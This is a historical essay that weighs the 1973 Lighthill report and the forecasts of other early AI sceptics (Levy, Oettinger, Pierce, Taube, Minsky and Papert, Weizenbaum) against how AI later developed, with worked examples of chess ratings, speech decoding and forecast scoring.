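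McCarthy's notes for the evening, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), again began with the claim that AI is the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from their uses and apart from how people and animals think. He also planned to defend research on games, using a Soviet colleague's description of chess as the fruit fly of AI. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are small and breed quickly. "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" he wrote. What geneticists learn from flies often holds for larger animals, but Lighthill had already argued in his report that methods which work in a toy world break down in a larger one because of the combinatorial explosion.

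The notes also ask why anyone should say the field had failed after only 25 years. During the debate, McCarthy pursued this point by comparing AI with turbulence, the irregular motion of air and water, which Lighthill's own colleagues had studied for a century without fully understanding it. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled being "completely floored" when Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. The BBC cut the exchange, but McCarthy thought viewers should have seen it to help them judge how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

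McCarthy may have exaggerated the story over the years. In a letter to the programme's producer a few months after the debate, McCarthy (1974) wrote only that Lighthill had called hydrodynamics "to some extent played out", and he described the editing as fair. Even the milder remark suggests that Lighthill set a high standard for continuing with any line of research. But the comparison doesn't help AI as much as McCarthy thought. Engineers had used partial knowledge of turbulence for decades, and Lighthill himself had used it to explain the noise of jet engines. McCarthy needed to show that a partial understanding of intelligence was already useful too, but in his review he had described AI's practical contributions as mostly peripheral to its central ideas.

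## Did events bear out the Lighthill report, and what did it change?

*What is science for?* cites a 1986 magazine interview with Lighthill headlined "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". His critics could answer that his report helped make the forecast come true by discouraging the people who funded AI. The report's effect on the field should therefore be considered separately from whether its forecasts were right.

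### What British AI lost

Popular histories often say that the British government responded by ending support for AI at nearly every university, but they disagree about how many it spared. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say two in their standard textbook, while other accounts name three: Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex.

Neither number seems to correspond to an actual decision. The Science Research Council judged applications through its boards and committees. Lighthill's report, reproduced by Chilton Computing, made no "detailed costed recommendations" and left decisions on projects to those bodies. The Council was still supporting AI six years later. In July 1979 a minister told the House of Commons that the Council regularly assessed this support and had begun a review of work relevant to robotics (Hansard, 1979).

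The report changed the mood among British academics. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among them that lasted a decade. This was an early AI winter, a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Grants probably became harder to win everywhere, and the universities in the popular accounts were those with groups strong enough to carry on.

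Edinburgh, Britain's oldest AI centre, had the most to lose. In 1974 a university committee under the physicist Norman Feather recommended keeping AI but replacing its School of four departments with a single one. Michie got a separate research unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff. The report wasn't the only reason, since two leading theorists, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, had just moved to computer science at the same university. Howe, who led the department from 1977 to 1996, records the department's staff posts but not its grants, so it is hard to say how much money it lost.

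The small department still did influential work. Edinburgh eventually got a DEC-10, the kind of American computer whose cost had worried the Council before the report, and David Warren wrote a version of the programming language Prolog for it. A Prolog programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. For example, from the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can infer that Ann is Carol's grandparent.

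Basic research also continued elsewhere. The Council helped pay for a vision project at Sussex later in the decade. At Essex, Patrick Hayes worked on a plan for expressing everyday knowledge of physical objects in logic, the sort of research Lighthill had seen no place for.

Britain's most important loss may have been Geoffrey Hinton, who began a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972 under Longuet-Higgins and later worked at Sussex. He wanted to study neural networks but had trouble getting funding in Britain, and moved to California. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularized backpropagation, the method researchers still use to train networks with many layers. Lighthill doesn't deserve all the blame, since neural networks were out of fashion in America too, and he had written that theoretical work on them had potential value.

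### Where the report came from

Historians had mostly studied the report's effects, but Jon Agar's *What is science for?* also examines its causes. It attributes the report in part to the Council's steering and to Lighthill's long-held preference for practical research. Years before he looked at AI, Lighthill was telling applied mathematicians that a successful school needs close contact with areas where people successfully apply its work. His advice that automation researchers should join up with control engineers repeats that rule almost exactly. This preference may be why he gave basic AI so little credit, but it doesn't mean the results were better than he said.

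Edinburgh's own troubles, which began before Lighthill wrote his report, also contributed. According to Howe, the Council invited Lighthill to review the field because it had heard about the discord among the senior staff. *What is science for?* quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who found that the group's publicity and its emphasis on research over teaching had made enemies in departments with heavy teaching loads.

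Lighthill later took credit for the recovery of AI at Edinburgh. In November 1982 he wrote to the Council's chairman, John Kingman, that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved "to the sidelines". This overstated the success of a department with four academic staff. But the reorganization did end the old structure, and the new department began to teach undergraduates, which its predecessors had never done.

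The report also did more damage than its wording justified, since Lighthill had supported work on automation and psychology. Martin Lam, a former civil servant, offers a plausible explanation in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990). He had once sat on a government research board and a jury in the same period, and found that members of both were honest and sensible but had no opinion at first and were grateful to anyone who expressed a strong one. He thinks the report influenced scientific committees in the same way, especially the great majority of people who had never read it and knew only that an eminent man was against AI.

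### Why the money came back

Britain returned to AI mainly because its officials and companies were afraid of falling behind Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to develop computers that would reason from stored knowledge. The project was based on logic programming, and Howe says that the University of Edinburgh's Prolog strongly influenced it.

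In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had basically agreed with Lighthill ten years earlier. In 1983 the government launched the Alvey Programme, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, whose committee had proposed it. The government planned for the programme to spend £350 million on advanced computing over five years, £200 million of it public money. The programme included AI under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

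The programme quickly created academic posts. Edinburgh's department grew from four academic staff to 15, and an official reviewer quoted by Lam estimated that the programme had added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI research in Britain. Lam was not impressed: he called these additions "an accumulation of means" and wanted to know what the new staff had produced.

### Did the verdict make itself true?

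Lighthill forecast that robot building would lose prestige and then funding. He helped bring this about in Britain, so the outcome there isn't evidence of foresight. But he also forecast that general-purpose programs would fall short of their builders' grander aims. British cuts could have caused that shortfall only if the lost research would have prevented it.

A rough calculation suggests that it wouldn't have. Michie had said that the United States did at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. Call the British effort 1 unit a year and the American effort 20, and suppose that together they would have reached some goal in 25 years. The goal then takes 25 × 21 = 525 units of work. If Britain had stopped completely, the Americans would have needed

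525 / 20 = 26.25 years

which is a delay of 15 months. Lam makes the same argument without numbers. AI research was going on all over the world, so he rules out the possibility that the field failed to blossom because Lighthill had nipped it in the bud.

This assumes that one researcher can replace another, which the careers of Warren and Hinton make doubtful. It also assumes that the report didn't affect other countries. Alan Bundy, who arrived in Edinburgh in 1971, says in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the report led to drastic cuts across the world. Howe, who was there too, thinks that America lost less confidence than Britain. American funders also had their own reasons for cuts, because from 1970 Congress pressed the Defense Department to pay only for research with a clear military use.

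The 1980s provide better evidence, because governments then spent heavily on symbolic AI and its general-purpose programs still failed, much as they had without that funding. The Fifth Generation project had money, good preparation and ten years. Lam reports that by the project's conference in late 1988, most of its goals were going to take far longer than planned, and some looked unattainable. The project ended in 1992 without producing anything like a general intelligence.

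There is no such test for neural networks, because hardly any funder in any country backed them generously between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. More money might have brought backpropagation into use sooner. But the networks that later succeeded also needed fast processors and huge collections of digital text and pictures, which no AI budget of the 1970s could have bought.

### The forecasts for 1997

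Lighthill looked 25 years ahead. The table compares his main forecasts with how things stood at about the end of that period.

| Forecast in 1972 | Situation in about 1997 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some areas of automation will make substantial progress, but not all will have striking successes | Programs read printed pages and took dictation, but translation still needed editors | Right |
| Computer studies of the nervous system will advance substantially | Computer models were a normal tool in psychology and neuroscience | Right |
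| Factory assembly may be among the most promising areas | Robots welded, painted and filled circuit boards, but people did much of the other assembly | Partly right |
| Databases will need techniques that suit their particular data | Specialized databases did well, but web search engines used one method for every subject | Partly right |
| General-purpose robots may fall short of their grander aims | No such robot existed | Right |
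| AI will split up, with its parts joining automation or psychology | Vision, speech and robotics had largely become separate fields | Mostly right |
| Nobody should expect general systems that learn to organize a large body of knowledge before 2000 | No such system existed | Right |

This is a good record, although several of the forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong. Lighthill did worse on some specific tasks. He had called handwriting "completely out of reach", and in 1990 Lam still mostly agreed, except for signatures and perhaps, in the future, postal codes. By then neural networks were already learning to read postal codes. Lam also wrote that nobody was selling a program that recognized continuous speech. In 1997 the American company Dragon Systems released one for ordinary dictation.

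Lighthill's classification obscured some relevant evidence about assembly. By 1973 Edinburgh's robot Freddy II could pick parts out of a heap and put them together, the job he considered promising for industry. Yet it came from Michie's robot builders, whose kind of work he thought had contributed little. Lighthill could have replied that such a robot belonged with automation. But its builders had also been studying how a machine can see and plan, so a research council that funded only one of these aims might have achieved neither.

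The split in AI didn't last. In 1998 Edinburgh merged its departments of AI, cognitive science and computer science into a School of Informatics. Over the next 25 years vision, speech and language came back together because researchers found that much the same kind of neural network worked for all three.

### The test of expert systems

Lighthill's central claim was that programs succeed when people build in detailed knowledge of one subject. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were a fair test of this claim because they consisted largely of such knowledge. Programmers interviewed a specialist and wrote the specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of rules.

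MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed to diagnose bacterial infections, had rules such as this one (in simplified form): if the organism is rod-shaped, doesn't hold a certain stain and grows without oxygen, then there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with strength 0.7, the program combined them as

0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88

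so that each piece of evidence removed part of the remaining doubt. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. Five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. But MYCIN could say nothing about a broken leg.

Commercial systems followed the same pattern. XCON, used by the computer maker DEC, worked out how to fit together the parts of an order. According to Lam, it and a companion program eventually approached 20,000 to 30,000 rules and handled more than 30,000 components. He counts such systems as strong support for Lighthill because they succeeded by concentrating on narrow subjects and working with human experts.

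They support him less completely than that. The part of MYCIN that applied the rules didn't depend on medicine. Its makers replaced the knowledge of infections with new rules for interpreting tests of lung function. Companies later sold similar rule-applying programs, called "shells", for use in any subject. This general machinery came out of the basic research that Lighthill wanted to break up.

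Expert systems also showed the weakness of relying on handwritten knowledge. DEC kept changing its products, so its staff had to keep rewriting XCON's rules, and many companies had abandoned their own systems by the early 1990s. Lighthill had identified handwritten knowledge as what worked in his day, but the approach was too expensive to extend very far.

### Getting around the combinatorial explosion

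Faster hardware helped less than one might expect. If each move in a game has b possible continuations, a computer that is S times as fast can look

log S / log b

moves further ahead. In chess b is about 35, so a machine a million times as fast gains 6 / 1.54 = 3.9 moves. Alpha-beta pruning can at best reduce b to its square root, which doubles the gain to 7.8. This was enough to beat the best human players, but in go, where b is about 250, the same machine without pruning gains only 2.5 moves.

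Better methods of calculation solved some problems. Lighthill thought that the combinatorial explosion would limit learning in speech recognition to tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. With 1,000 words there are 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible ten-word sentences, and no computer could score them all. But if the score for each word depends only on the sound and the word before it, a program can go through the sentence from left to right and keep, for each of the 1,000 words, only the best sequence that ends in it. Each of the nine steps between words takes 1,000 × 1,000 comparisons, nine million in all, and the result is the same as if the program had scored every sentence. Andrew Viterbi had published this method in 1967 for decoding radio signals. It is a general technique that requires no knowledge of what the speaker is talking about.

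In games, a program that judges positions well doesn't have to look far ahead. In the chess programs of 1972, people supplied this judgment. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network that learned to judge backgammon positions for itself. Backgammon has 21 different rolls of two dice and about 20 ways to play each, so every turn multiplies the possibilities by about 400, which makes searching far ahead impractical.

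Tesauro's network estimated the chance of winning from each position while it played against itself. After each turn it corrected its earlier estimate V by a fraction a of the difference from the later estimate V′:

new V = V + a × (V′ − V)

If the program estimated its chance of winning at 60%, then at 50% after the next turn, and a was 0.1, it lowered the first estimate to 59%. At the end of a game, the actual result, 1 or 0, replaced V′. Over many games, the results came to affect the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. After 1.5 million training games, the program lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

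Chess programs later changed in the same way. In 2020 Stockfish, one of the strongest, began using a neural network to score positions, and by 2024 it had dropped its handwritten scoring. Lighthill's remark that the intelligence in a chess program is human was fair in 1972, but it doesn't describe a program that learned how to score positions.

Large language models avoid the explosion that worried Lighthill most, in the number of ways to combine stored facts, because they don't search through those combinations. To produce each word, a model performs at most about two arithmetic operations per weight, plus some work that depends on the length of the text. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that such models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. Ten times as many facts would therefore need about ten times as many weights and ten times as much computing, which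 is expensive but possible.

The combinatorial explosion is still a problem. A model may connect the wrong facts, and on a hard problem it may have to try many approaches before one works. Modern encryption is safe only because some searches remain too large for any computer. Lighthill was right that the obstacle was serious, but wrong to treat it as equally serious for every general method.

### Traffic across the bridge

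Tesauro's learning rule also proved useful for studying the brain. In 1997, the last year of Lighthill's forecast, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used it to explain recordings from monkeys. Certain brain cells that release dopamine fired when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. If a light always came on before the juice, the cells gradually began to fire at the light instead. If the juice failed to arrive, they briefly stopped firing. The cells behaved as if they were signalling the difference between what the animal expected and what it got, which is roughly what V′ − V measures in the program.

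Researchers had developed this kind of rule to make machines learn, and earlier versions went back to Samuel's checkers program. In this case, then, general AI research clearly contributed to the study of the nervous system, which Lighthill thought it had hardly done.

Ideas also passed from neuroscience to computing. David Hubel, whom Lighthill thanked for his help, had discovered with Torsten Wiesel that cells in the visual cortex each respond to edges in one small part of the view. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima modelled a neural network on this arrangement, and the networks that read postal codes had a similar structure. Lighthill had expected brain models to succeed by staying close to biology, but these networks succeeded without doing so. Backpropagation worked on computers, but in 1989 Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, objected that real nerve cells were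 unlikely to learn that way.

### What general-purpose models refute

Lighthill described the main goal of robot building as a general-purpose program that solves problems over a wide field as people do. By 2026 large language models could hold conversations, translate and prove new theorems, so they meet that description for mental work, though not yet for physical work such as housework. Lighthill was right in 1972 to call the goal "as remote as ever". The models arrived more than twenty years after the end of the twentieth century, so they don't contradict his claim about timing. The scientists who wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s were badly wrong.

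His claim about method held for about forty years and then failed. In the 2025 translation tests, for example, a general-purpose model won most of the contests in which a machine beat the human translation. In 2019 Richard Sutton, who had developed much of the theory behind Tesauro's rule, argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, done well for a while, and then lost to general methods of search and learning that made better use of growing computer power.

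Language models contain far more human knowledge than any expert system, which supports Lighthill's observation that knowledge matters. But he expected people to work out the relevant knowledge separately for each subject, and nobody did this for the language models. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed even less help. In 2017, given only the rules and no human games, it learned to play chess better than any person.

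McCarthy made the better long-range forecast. Although he complained about general schemes for intelligence, he thought one of them would "most likely" prove adequate in the end. But he was wrong about the order of events. He reported that most AI researchers wanted more progress on representing knowledge before they expected machines to acquire it for themselves, and neural networks learned to do both at once.

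If the council had paid for more of the robots and block-stacking programs of 1972, language models might not have arrived any sooner, because they did not develop from that work. Sutherland's case for basic research into the mechanisms of intelligent behaviour has held up better, since learning in neural networks is one such mechanism.

Lighthill suggested that software "may" never reproduce the brain's ability to organize itself. Events have gone against even this cautious suggestion, since neural networks now organize large amounts of knowledge through training, though they need far more examples than a child does.

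Lighthill refused to look beyond 2000, which kept him from the wild speculation he disliked in others. It also excluded the period when general-purpose AI finally worked, so he could be right about nearly everything up to 1997 and still give poor advice about basic research.

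## How did other sceptics of the time do?

People remember Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Lighthill partly because much of what they said came true for a while. Several of their contemporaries also doubted what computers would do, and some of them were more accurate. These other sceptics are not a random sample, because we know only of those who published their doubts, bet money on them or had the power to act on them. Nobody knows how many people quietly disbelieved the forecasts of the 1960s or how accurate those people were.

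### Levy's bet on chess

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that none would, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

Levy was earning £895 a year as a programming assistant, so he had staked more than half his salary. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he says he felt safe because he had easily beaten an American program a few weeks earlier. Seymour Papert heard about the bet later and offered to bet on five years instead of ten. Levy said that would be unfair to Papert, and they agreed on £250 over ten years. Edward Kozdrowicki, who wrote chess programs, bet another £250. In about 1974 Michie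 doubled his stake, bringing the total to £1,250.

Levy's first formal challenge came in April 1977, against Northwestern University's Chess 4.5. According to Carnegie-Mellon University's *Chess match* (1977), the program had a rating of 2070 and Levy had one of 2375. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points below an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the available points. For a gap of 305 points that is 0.15. Hans Berliner, a chess master and AI researcher, put the program's chance of winning at about one in ten. Levy won the first game, so there was no need for a second.

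Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in August and September 1978, against an improved version called Chess 4.7. The program calculated every short sequence of captures and threats but nothing beyond a certain depth. Levy therefore made quiet moves with a purpose beyond that depth and waited for the program to weaken its own position. In *The Spectator*, Levy (1978) called this "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully". He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. Since he needed only half a point from the remaining three games, he tried to out-calculate the program in the fourth as an experiment, and lost. He returned to quiet moves in the fifth game and won the match by 3½ to 1½.

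McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter. He wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute-force search. This was a poor excuse, since brute force hadn't beaten Levy either. Michie and Papert also paid, but Levy says Kozdrowicki never did.

Levy won a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He then helped fund a $5,000 prize for the first program to win a match against him. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, won it in December 1989 by beating him four games to nil, the score Levy had predicted.

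### Levy's other forecasts

Levy's bet was a model of sceptical forecasting because it had a date, a stake and a clear test. He was less reliable on when a program would become world champion, a question Deep Blue in effect settled in 1997.

| Date | Levy's view | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | An electronic world champion belongs in science fiction | Wrong |
| 1978 | It may well happen "within a decade or two" | Right |
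| 1986 | 1994, from a trend line (1997 as Levy remembered it) | At most three years early |
| 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Before the 1997 match | Deep Blue can't have improved enough to beat Kasparov | Wrong |

In the 1973 remark, reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, Levy was also "tempted to speculate" that no program would earn the title of International Master before 2000. This forecast was wrong in substance. Programs couldn't hold official titles, but Deep Thought had beaten three grandmasters by the end of 1989, according to The Spectator (1989).

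For the 1986 forecast, Levy plotted how well programs had performed against people each year and extended a straight line. The date such a line gives depends heavily on its slope. In 1977 Chess 4.5 was rated 2070 and the best human players about 2800. A program gaining 40 points a year would close that gap by 1995, while one gaining 30 would take until 2001. The date Levy's line gave is also in some doubt. He recalled in 2005 that it had pointed to exactly 1997, but Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion, give the date in his own 1991 book as 1994.

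Either way, the line was more accurate than the experts. In a 1989 survey for the book, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would defeat the world champion. Excluding those who answered "never", the average was 2005. Robert Hyatt, the main author of Cray Blitz, said 2000, but by 1993 he had moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent years working on how to tell whether an isolated advanced pawn is strong or weak, which programs judged badly. He described this weakness accurately, but Deep Blue still beat the world champion in 1997.

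Levy had a similar experience with one chess ending, king, rook and pawn against king and rook. In 1974 he bet some American programmers $100 that they couldn't make a computer play it correctly within a year, and they paid up without having started. In 1977 he bet the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov a case of Scotch on the same ending, and lost about a year later.

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, heard Levy say in 1974 that computers would never master this ending. Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy* quotes Thompson's account of going to his room to work out how many positions there were. The pawn can stand on 48 squares and each of the other four pieces on 64, and either side may be to move, so there are at most

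48 × 64^4 × 2 ≈ 1.6 billion

positions. A computer can start from the finished games, work backwards and store the correct result for each position. After that it only has to look up the answer. Levy objected that the ending required looking too many moves ahead, but the table doesn't require looking ahead at all. His claim about method was sound for the programs he knew, and he had mistaken it for a claim about limits.

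### Oettinger on translation and print

Anthony Oettinger of Harvard began by developing tools for machine translation. In the early 1950s he proposed an automatic dictionary that would print the usual English equivalents of each Russian word. An English-speaking specialist would then work out the meaning, discard the article, or send it to a translator.

In *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation* (1963), Oettinger still defended this device because experiments had shown that specialists could use it, but he objected to people who presented it as a translator. The designers of one well-publicized system had given nearly every word a single English equivalent, which made the output look tidy. When that equivalent was wrong, readers had no alternatives to choose from and had to consult a human translator.

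Oettinger based his doubts about full automation on his own group's results. Their program printed every grammatical structure its rules allowed for a sentence, and found far more ambiguity than anyone had expected. He gave the example of a sentence about refusing licences to people "who apply for marriage licenses wearing shorts or pedal pushers". Pedal pushers are calf-length trousers, but the grammar also allows readings in which the licences are wearing the shorts, or the people pedal pushers as others pedal bicycles. Nobody knew how to make a program choose the most likely reading in context.

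Oettinger agreed with most of Bar-Hillel's criticism, but not with his fear that the simpler kinds of grammar would need an unmanageable number of rules. He answered that his group had started with 3,500 rules and cut them to 2,100 while making the grammar slightly more powerful.

His forecasts were modest, and most of them proved correct. He expected cooperation between people and machines to become gradually more useful, and as a short-term measure he recommended training more specialists to read a second language. He didn't say that full automation was impossible or predict how long it would take, which turned out to be more than fifty years.

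He made his forecast about print-reading devices because typing a text into the machine cost more per word than processing it. He thought that "in the foreseeable future" they would handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typewritten pages. In 1976 Ray Kurzweil introduced a machine that read books aloud to blind people and could cope with most common typefaces. The forecast had held for about 13 years, a respectable result given that it set no date.

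Oettinger was too pessimistic about searching for information. He wrote that grammatical ambiguity raised serious doubts about automating both search and translation. The web search engines of the 1990s avoided the problem by matching words and counting links instead of analysing grammar.

### Pierce on speech recognition

In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, wrote in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition was "severely limited". He also quoted the psychologist William James as saying that much of what we think we hear "is supplied from our memory". IEEE (2021) reproduces both passages.

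*Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), which takes its title from Pierce's letter, summarizes his argument. Pierce argued that native speakers of English can follow a conversation on a noisy train that fluent foreigners can't, because listeners constantly guess what the speaker is saying. He concluded that a machine for typing general speech was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and knowledge of the language comparable to a native speaker's. He also accused the field of wasting money and learning nothing definite from its experiments.

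Pierce was a senior manager at Bell Laboratories. Furui writes that Pierce's opinion led the laboratory to stop its research on speech recognition, which resumed some years later under Fumitada Itakura, a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

Other organizations carried on. In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency started a programme on connected speech. Steve Crocker, who oversaw its first years, says in *Historical Tracing from Concept to Reality over 5 decades?* (Gilmore, 2020) that the machine had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken by men in standard American English in quiet surroundings, with no limit on processing time. IBM also began a long project in the 1970s, under Fred Jelinek. Pierce's letter set Bell Laboratories back some years but probably didn't delay the field much.

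Jelinek's group treated recognition as a guessing problem, much as Pierce had, but used statistics to do the guessing. Their program looked for the sequence of words that maximized

P(words) × P(sound | words)

IBM's translation researchers later borrowed this rule, including the use of a large collection of text to estimate the first probability. Suppose the program hears a phrase that could be "I scream" or "ice cream", and that the sound fits "I scream" slightly better, by 0.6 to 0.4. If "ice cream" is 1,000 times as likely after "she bought some", the scores are

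"I scream": 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
"ice cream": 0.4 × 1,000 = 400

and the program prints "ice cream". The text it learned from does the work of James's memory.

By the mid-1990s such programs took unrestricted dictation with reasonable accuracy, according to *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013). *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) reports that neural networks overtook the older systems from 2012. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system got 5.9% of the words wrong in a standard set of telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. IBM soon argued that careful transcribers could reach 5.1%, so machines may have needed another year to match them.

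Pierce was right that general-purpose recognition was far away and that a machine couldn't simply identify one sound after another. He was wrong that it would need something like a native speaker's intelligence, because the dictation programs of the 1990s worked without it. His complaint about the field's methods was fair, and researchers eventually dealt with it. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, gives Jelinek much of the credit for making competitive evaluation standard in such research. Requiring every group to run its program on the same test makes it much easier to see whether anyone has learned anything.

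### Taube's argument from meaning

Mortimer Taube made the most sweeping claims of these sceptics in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961). He argued that computers carry out only formal operations on symbols, and that because the meaning of ordinary language isn't formal, machines could not translate, learn or think as people do. He was describing a limit on machines, so he didn't need to give a date. He also accused researchers of writing about unbuilt machines as if they existed.

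The second charge found some support. Oettinger cited the book when he complained of "blatant press agentry" in machine translation. The argument about limits had much less influence, and it seems no one answered it at length, as Papert answered Dreyfus.

The indexing system that made Taube's name suggests what was wrong with his argument. It kept a card for each important word, listing the numbers of the documents about that subject. If the card for "wing" lists documents 12, 45 and 81, and the card for "vibration" lists 45 and 90, then document 45 is probably about vibrating wings. Comparing the numbers is a purely formal operation, but it finds the right document because people chose the words for their meaning. Large language models also perform formal operations on symbols that people chose for their meaning, and they translate well. People still dispute whether these models think, but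 Taube was wrong about translation and learning.

### What "Perceptrons" proved and what it guessed

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert were optimistic about AI as a whole but sceptical about neural networks. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) is unusual among sceptical works because it consists mostly of proofs.

The perceptron that Minsky and Papert studied has many detectors, each of which signals whether a certain pattern is present in a picture. It switches on if the weighted total of these signals exceeds a threshold. They proved that if every detector covers only a small area, no choice of weights will make the perceptron recognize whether a drawing is all in one piece.

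A drawing of three long parallel lines shows why. At each end, a short bar joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both bars go to the same outer line, the other outer line is left separate, so the drawing is in one piece only if one bar goes up and the other goes down.

No detector is wide enough to see both ends. The total is therefore M + L + R, where M comes from the detectors that see neither end, L from those at the left and R from those at the right. Write L₁ and R₁ when the bar goes up, L₂ and R₂ when it goes down, and t for the threshold. The perceptron must switch on for the two connected drawings:

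M + L₁ + R₂ > t
M + L₂ + R₁ > t

and stay off for the two others:

M + L₁ + R₁ ≤ t
M + L₂ + R₂ ≤ t

Adding the first pair gives 2M + L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂ > 2t. Adding the second pair gives the same sum, but requires it to be at most 2t. These contradict each other, so no such weights exist.

These 1969 results still hold, but they apply only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had no theorem against deeper networks. They guessed that these would be sterile, but called this an "intuitive judgment" and considered it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" it. Their main reason was that nobody had a good way to train such networks. Rosenblatt's procedure was certain to find suitable weights for a single layer if any existed, but there was no comparable guarantee for several layers.

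There is still no general proof that training a deep network will find a solution, but backpropagation usually works well enough without one. In the 1988 expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, two years after backpropagation became popular, Minsky and Papert argued that its successes so far involved small problems and might not extend to large ones. Their doubt was reasonable at the time, but the networks that recognized speech and photographs from 2012 onwards removed it.

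The conjecture was about method and set no date. It was wrong, though a small part of it still holds. Minsky and Papert had also proved that a perceptron can't determine whether the number of lit points is odd unless at least one of its detectors takes input from every point. Deep networks can represent the answer, but in 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the usual training methods fail badly when a network has to learn which points to count.

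Papert had also been the most confident of Levy's opponents. He overestimated the chess programs of his day and underestimated neural networks, so his scepticism about one approach did not make him cautious about its rivals.

### Weizenbaum on what computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected on moral grounds in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and was alarmed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. He argued that computers ought not to replace judges or therapists, even if they could do the work, because people in such situations are owed the understanding of another human being. He also opposed research on speech recognition, partly because governments could use it to monitor telephone calls. He doubted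 that a machine without a human life could ever fully understand people, but his moral argument didn't depend on that. Technical progress therefore can't refute it, and accurate speech recognition makes his worry about surveillance more serious.

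## How much does a sceptic's correct forecast tell us?

Most of the sceptics of the 1960s and 1970s were right that the promised machines would not arrive on time. That is not necessarily a good reason to trust what they said about whether the machines would ever arrive, because a forecast of failure can come true for several reasons. Many old forecasts are also too vague to score.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

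Few long-range forecasts are as easy to settle as Levy's chess bet. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* tries to assess how accurate people are when they forecast ten or more years ahead, but finds that most old forecasts provide little evidence. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 came true only if a machine that can only play chess counts. Bar-Hillel's "foreseeable future" and Dreyfus's boundary that "may be near" are similarly vague.

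Forecasters of that period also rarely said how confident they were. Suppose that two people make ten forecasts each and both get five right, but one was 90% sure every time and the other only 50% sure. A common measure, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it and averages the results. Lower is better. The confident forecaster scores

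(5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.41

and the cautious one scores 0.25. Without the probabilities, their records look identical. Simon gave none for his four predictions, and his critics gave none either.

Modern surveys do ask for numerical forecasts, but the reported result has to match the question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025), objected that the survey had instead asked what share of the panel would pick "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who felt certain that 23% of the panel would pick it might still think rapid progress almost impossible.

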